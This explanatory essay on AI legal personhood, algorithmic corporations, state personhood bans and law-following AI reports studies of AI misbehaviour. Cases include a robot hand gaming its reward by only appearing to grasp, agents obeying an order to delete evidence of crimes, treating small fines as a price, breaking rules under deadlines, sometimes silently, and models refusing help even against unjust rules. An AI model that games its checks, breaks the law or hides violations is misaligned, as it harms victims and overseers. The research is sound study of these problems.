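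Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to a human who may be responsible for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity means working out which collection of copies, models and subagents counts as one agent with one set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If the twins share everything and are happy whenever either succeeds, the law has to punish both.

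Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Like any other company, it is a legal person. Its owners must identify themselves, and a change of owner takes effect only once it is publicly recorded. The company has a secure digital certificate, which the owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can delegate limited powers to other agents, and the law treats an action as the company's only if it carries the certificate.

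This links actions to owners fairly directly. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the company's need for money and computing power. An AI manager with a goal will avoid sharing control of those resources with agents that have other goals, because those agents might waste the resources or expose the company to damages. A-corps that choose badly should run out of money. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act as single agents with coherent goals, and to obey the law because breaking it is expensive.

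The three also apply the idea to Argentina in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They think Milei was right to make an automated company's assets available to its victims, but they also think the bill gave victims no way to find out which company's agents had harmed them. They would add a public digital registry, disclosure of owners, and compulsory registration in fields such as finance and healthcare. With these additions, they argue, personhood would restrain AI agents, and Harari's "master key" argument would be much weaker.

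The A-corp is a considerable improvement on the ownerless LLC and addresses some of LoPucki's and Harari's fears. It works best for contracts, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. An agent that breaks into a computer network does not need anyone's consent and has good reason not to present a certificate. Investigators would then have to trace it some other way, perhaps through the computing power it used, which is why compulsory registration is so important.

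Knowing the right defendant also does not ensure that it can pay. If the drone company were an A-corp with the same assets and insurance, the victims would know whom to sue but would still be $1.95 million short, unless the owners could reasonably have prevented the accident and a court held them responsible. The argument from incentives has the same weakness as before, because a manager that protects the company's resources would have only $50,000 to protect.

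### State bans on AI personhood

Some American states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI, though counts differ. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* lists bills in twelve states since 2022, including some with only related provisions, and reports that four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states and, in late June 2026, still listed Tennessee's bill as pending.

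North Dakota hardly belongs on the list. Its bill began as a ban on personhood that covered even corporations, but legislators removed the ban and passed a general definition of "person" instead (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Idaho and Utah are the clear cases. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

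Neither ban appears to apply to a company run by an AI. Both leave corporate personhood in place, and the text in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation* expressly protects business entities that the state recognised before 1 July 2022. Since the LLC is the legal person in Bayern's scheme, a court could enforce its contracts without treating the AI as a legal person. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, wants Idaho to repeal its ban because she sees tension between it and AI-run corporations. A court might share her concern, but the wording gives it little reason to invalidate the company.

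This gap matters because some supporters of the bans share Gervais and Nay's goal of accountability. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Maynard, said the aim was to ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. A ban would stop a carmaker from arguing that the car itself should pay, but it would not, on its own, stop the carmaker from putting its cars into an LLC with $50,000 in assets and letting an AI manage the LLC.

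Ohio's House Bill 469, which was still pending in June 2026, would go further. According to BeInCrypto, it would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager over people in any workplace or organisation, and from independently holding or controlling property. It would also make a human criminally liable when an AI breaks the law. Those rules would apply directly to AI-run companies. A founder might try to avoid them by forming the LLC in another state, unless Ohio applied the ban to any company that does business in Ohio.

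## Can law be built into how an AI behaves?

Gervais and Nay's last claim is that if an AI agent is going to run a company, developers should train it on law so that it obeys the law without first being sued. The idea comes from an article Nay wrote before he worked with Gervais.

### Law as a source of goals

Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, started from a familiar problem in machine learning. Developers train an agent by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward never covers everything they care about. In one of his examples, a robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball, and a person watching through a camera supplied the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Developers can correct a mistake like that once they see it, but they can't write a rule for every situation an agent will meet.

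People who draft contracts and statutes have the same difficulty, and they often deal with it by using standards, such as reasonable care or good faith, which courts apply to new facts. Nay proposed that AI learn these standards from legal texts and lawyers. He also argued that law is the most legitimate source of a society's values because, unlike surveys or developers' own beliefs, it comes with an authoritative way of settling disagreements, through the courts. He conceded that law partly reflects who has held political power.

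In that article, Nay mainly wanted AI to learn from law what people mean and value, and he contrasted this with "more prosaic" uses of law, such as deterrence. He was less concerned with stopping AI from breaking the law, but by the time he wrote with Gervais, obedience had become the main aim. Obedience is harder to achieve, because a model can learn a great deal from law without treating it as binding.

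### Teaching reasonable care

Suppose the drone company from the previous section is subject to a regulation that forbids flying in winds above 25 miles an hour. The wind is at 24, the gusts are getting stronger, and the route to the clinic crosses a school playground at lunchtime. The flight would comply with the letter of the regulation, so an agent that checked only the wind speed would take off. But the company also owes the children a duty of reasonable care, and a careful operator would wait or fly around the school.

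Gervais and Nay propose four methods that could teach an agent the broader duty:

- Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples. Here lawyers would label many descriptions of flights as careful or careless, and the model would learn to give the same answers.
- They can use reinforcement learning from lawyers' feedback. The agent produces two plans for the flight, a lawyer picks the better one, and training makes similar plans more likely.
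- Legal experts can write the agent's instructions, or prompt. These might tell it to weigh the chance of an accident, the harm it would do and the cost of avoiding it.
- A second model can judge whether a plan meets the legal standard, and developers can use its verdicts to guide the model that flies the drones.

The last method is the easiest to apply at scale, since no lawyer could review every flight. It also brings back the problem of the robot hand, because an agent rewarded in training for satisfying the judge may learn to write plans that only sound careful.

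Still, a model that can read a standard is an advance on older attempts to turn law into code. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, they produced significantly different numbers and types of tickets. Programmers are even less likely to agree on how to code a standard like reasonable care.

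Understanding the law better does not necessarily make an agent respect its spirit, though. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether language models could analyse and invent ways to minimise American taxes, and one model found an apparently new strategy. A tax agency could use such a model to find loopholes and close them, but an AI manager working to raise profits could use the same ability to exploit them without breaking any rules.

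### What the 2023 tests measured

When Gervais and Nay wrote their paper, most of the evidence that models could handle law came from tests of legal knowledge and reasoning. Nay co-wrote two of those tests.

In *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys*, Nay, Karamardian and colleagues (2023) collected 28,700 answers to multiple-choice questions from four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4. A program generated the questions with new names and numbers, so the models could not have seen them in training. In one question, Zahra dies and leaves Dylan property worth $41,000, which he later sells for $37,000. Under tax law, his starting cost is the property's value at her death, so he has a loss of $4,000.

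The researchers gave the models either the question alone or the question with lecture notes, passages found by a search tool, or the exact provision they needed. Each newer model did better than the last. GPT-4 did best when it had the right provision, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, but it still fell short of a professional tax lawyer.

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, tested 20 models on 162 tasks, many of which lawyers had designed. GPT-4 led in every category of legal reasoning, with these average scores out of 100:

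| Kind of task | GPT-4's average |
|---|---|
| Spotting the legal issue | 82.9 |
| Recalling the rule | 59.2 |
| Applying the rule (correctness of the explanation) | 82.2 |
| Reaching the right conclusion | 89.9 |
| Interpreting legal text | 75.2 |
| Understanding legal argument | 79.4 |

Its weakness in recalling rules is fairly easy to remedy, because an agent can look them up. The scores are also out of date. Later work supports training models specifically on law. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on German tax law and tested it on 115 questions from university examinations. It consistently beat general models of similar size and sometimes beat much larger ones.

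The more serious limitation is that both 2023 tests mostly asked questions with a correct answer. Nay and colleagues chose tax law partly for that reason. But two good lawyers might disagree about whether the drone should fly. The tests also could not show whether a model would act on the right answer. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues found that evaluations still focused mainly on how well AI performs legal tasks.

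### Do agents obey the law while they work?

Some models are good at refusing to help with obvious crimes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who sent eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war. Most refused more than 90% of the requests.

Results were more mixed when the order came from an employer. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells an agent to protect the company's profits by deleting evidence of crimes. In ten runs each, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, and Grok-4 obeyed half the time. So developers can build agents that reliably refuse such an order, at least in a simple test, but not all developers have done so.

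Most of a company's legal risks come up in ordinary work, where nobody mentions a crime. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models routine requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The models acted lawfully in only 38% to 55% of runs. The researchers also tried adding the text of the relevant law to the instructions for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it made almost no difference. The percentages are rough because the researchers expanded 60 handwritten requests into 600, which lowered their quality. Still, the result suggests that giving an agent the text of a law does not ensure that it will obey it.

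Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, compared agents with people by asking 11 models and 176 human participants to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and pitch decks. Half the pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and each file carried a notice of its status.

When the instructions didn't mention copyright, people chose a copyrighted picture about 36% of the time, compared with about 38% for Claude 4.5 Opus and about 50% for Llama-4-Scout, the rate expected from random choice. An explicit instruction to respect intellectual property reduced the human rate to between zero and 7%, depending on the task, and the models' rates to roughly 10% to 25%. An untrained employee is therefore not much more careful than a good agent without such an instruction, but is considerably more reliable after receiving one.

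The user's attitude also mattered. When the request was urgent and told the agent not to worry about licences, the open-weight models, which anyone can download, broke the law more often than under neutral instructions, while the proprietary models broke it less often. Hui and colleagues suggest that even a dismissive mention of copyright may have made the proprietary models more likely to comply with the law.

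### When a fine becomes a price

Gervais and Nay expect an AI manager to obey the law because breaking it would be expensive for the company. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) test that expectation most directly in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* They had 12 models each act as a purchasing assistant buying printer toner. A state regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the regulation cost the company an extra $2,400.

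Ten of the models obeyed every time when the regulation was phrased as a command with no mention of a penalty. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400. Five models still obeyed every time, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%. If the chance of a fine is 10%, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $240, a tenth of what the company saves. Some agents seem to have treated the fine as worth paying. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini 3 Flash again obeyed every time.

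This is awkward for Gervais and Nay's argument from incentives. The argument holds when a penalty is big enough and likely enough, but a weak penalty can be worse than none. The drone company faces a weak penalty for a $3 million accident because it has only $50,000 of its own to lose.

Deadlines reduced compliance even more. With a neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in all 12 models when the request was urgent. An instruction to follow every applicable law, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. Ten of the models were open-weight and none was among the strongest available by late 2026, so newer agents may do better. But businesses have deadlines every day, so an agent that obeys the law only when there is plenty of time is not much use as a manager.

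An agent can also break the law because it gets the facts wrong. Suppose a company asks an agent to practise breaking into a simulated network, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. The agent ignores signs that the systems are real and breaks into another company's network. To avoid this, it would need to check carefully whether the systems were real, as well as know that hacking is illegal.

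### A second agent to check the first

An agent trained to obey the law makes legal judgements about its own work, while an AI compliance agent is a separate system that checks or guides that work. Nay and colleagues had already suggested both approaches in 2023, when they wrote that legal skill could help a model "self-police" or help a separate model to check it.

The separate agent has some practical advantages. It has no deliveries to make, so deadlines are less likely to affect its decisions. Its supplier can update it when the law changes without retraining the agent that flies the drones. It can also be simple. Hui and colleagues examined 100 copyright violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the file's copyright information. A checker that always opened this information could prevent those violations with almost no legal reasoning.

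The toner experiment also supports this. When a user asked an agent to double-check its choice, agents that had broken the regulation often corrected themselves, while those that had obeyed it mostly kept their choice. In 96% of violations, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, which a checker reading that reasoning could have noticed. In the other 4%, the checker would have had to look at the purchase itself. Mistral Small was among the most compliant models, yet it had the highest share of these silent violations, at 7.4%.

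A compliance agent may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks if both run on the same model. It also can't block an action unless the company gives it the power to do so. An owner who wants illegal profits could adjust it or turn it off, so it works best if an outsider controls it.

That outsider could be a company like Nay's Norm AI, whose market would grow if the law required businesses to use compliance agents. Nay's financial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but regulators should want tests by people with no stake in the results. The experiments above suggest that checking helps, though none of them tested a commercial compliance agent.

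### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make a similar proposal without the AI-run company. They want agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe published an early version online in 2022, and Nay cited it in *Law Informs Code*. Both proposals rely on language models being able to read ordinary legal text.

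Gervais and Nay think mainly about harm by businesses, which people can sue, while O'Keefe and colleagues are especially worried about harm by governments, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, but that safeguard would disappear if a government replaced its officials with agents that obeyed every order, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen". They therefore want the law to require law-following design in high-stakes settings, before any harm occurs.

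They would also impose legal duties on the agents themselves. They argue that the law currently addresses its commands only to humans, even when it regulates a corporation. They accept that their proposal would be a significant change and compare it to the invention of corporate personhood.

But an AI agent could have legal duties without being a full legal person. Although personhood normally combines duties with rights, a legislature could impose the duties alone. A statute could forbid AI agents to enter computer systems without permission. It could punish the developer or user for any violation, so the agent would not need money of its own to pay penalties.

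For enforcement, an AI agent's legal duty is largely a duty on humans, much as a safety standard for brakes is a duty on carmakers, because a victim can collect nothing from an agent with no property. The duty is still useful in design. Much of the law applies only to persons, so an agent's action might not count as illegal at all, and an instruction to refuse illegal actions would then be unclear. If the agent has duties of its own, engineers know which actions it must refuse, though not in every case, because some offences depend on intent and people disagree about whether software can have any.

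### Who decides what the law requires?

When the law is vague, Nay says, courts have the final word and legal experts can supply an answer until a court rules. No court will rule on the drone flight before take-off, so the lawyers who label the training examples would decide what counts as reasonable. The developer would probably choose and pay them. A company's lawyers tend to ask what conduct their client could defend, which may fall short of what a judge would expect. Developers could reduce this bias by publishing the examples and having lawyers who usually represent victims help label them.

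Human managers also rely on their own lawyers, but not all on the same ones. If thousands of companies used the same model, one mistaken reading of the law could quickly become standard practice. *Superintelligence and Law* similarly warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on legal roles.

Laws also conflict. The drone might carry a medicine that is legal where it takes off and banned where it lands. An agent could stop and ask a person, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. That seems right when the decision can wait, but a patient may need the medicine within the hour, and refusing to fly might break the company's contract with the clinic. Such conflicts could come up often, because O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have legal duties about as broad as a human's.

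Unjust laws are the hardest case. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. People have sometimes been right to break the law, as when they sheltered escaped slaves. A law-following agent could still refuse a cruel but legal order, because the law permits many things without requiring them. But it could not refuse if the law required the cruelty, for example by ordering it to report the people in hiding.

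Nay argues that if law guides powerful AI, taking part in politics to improve the law will matter even more. That is a reasonable answer in a working democracy, although reform may come too late for the people an unjust law is already harming. Under a dictatorship, an agent that faithfully followed the law would help enforce whatever the ruler enacted.
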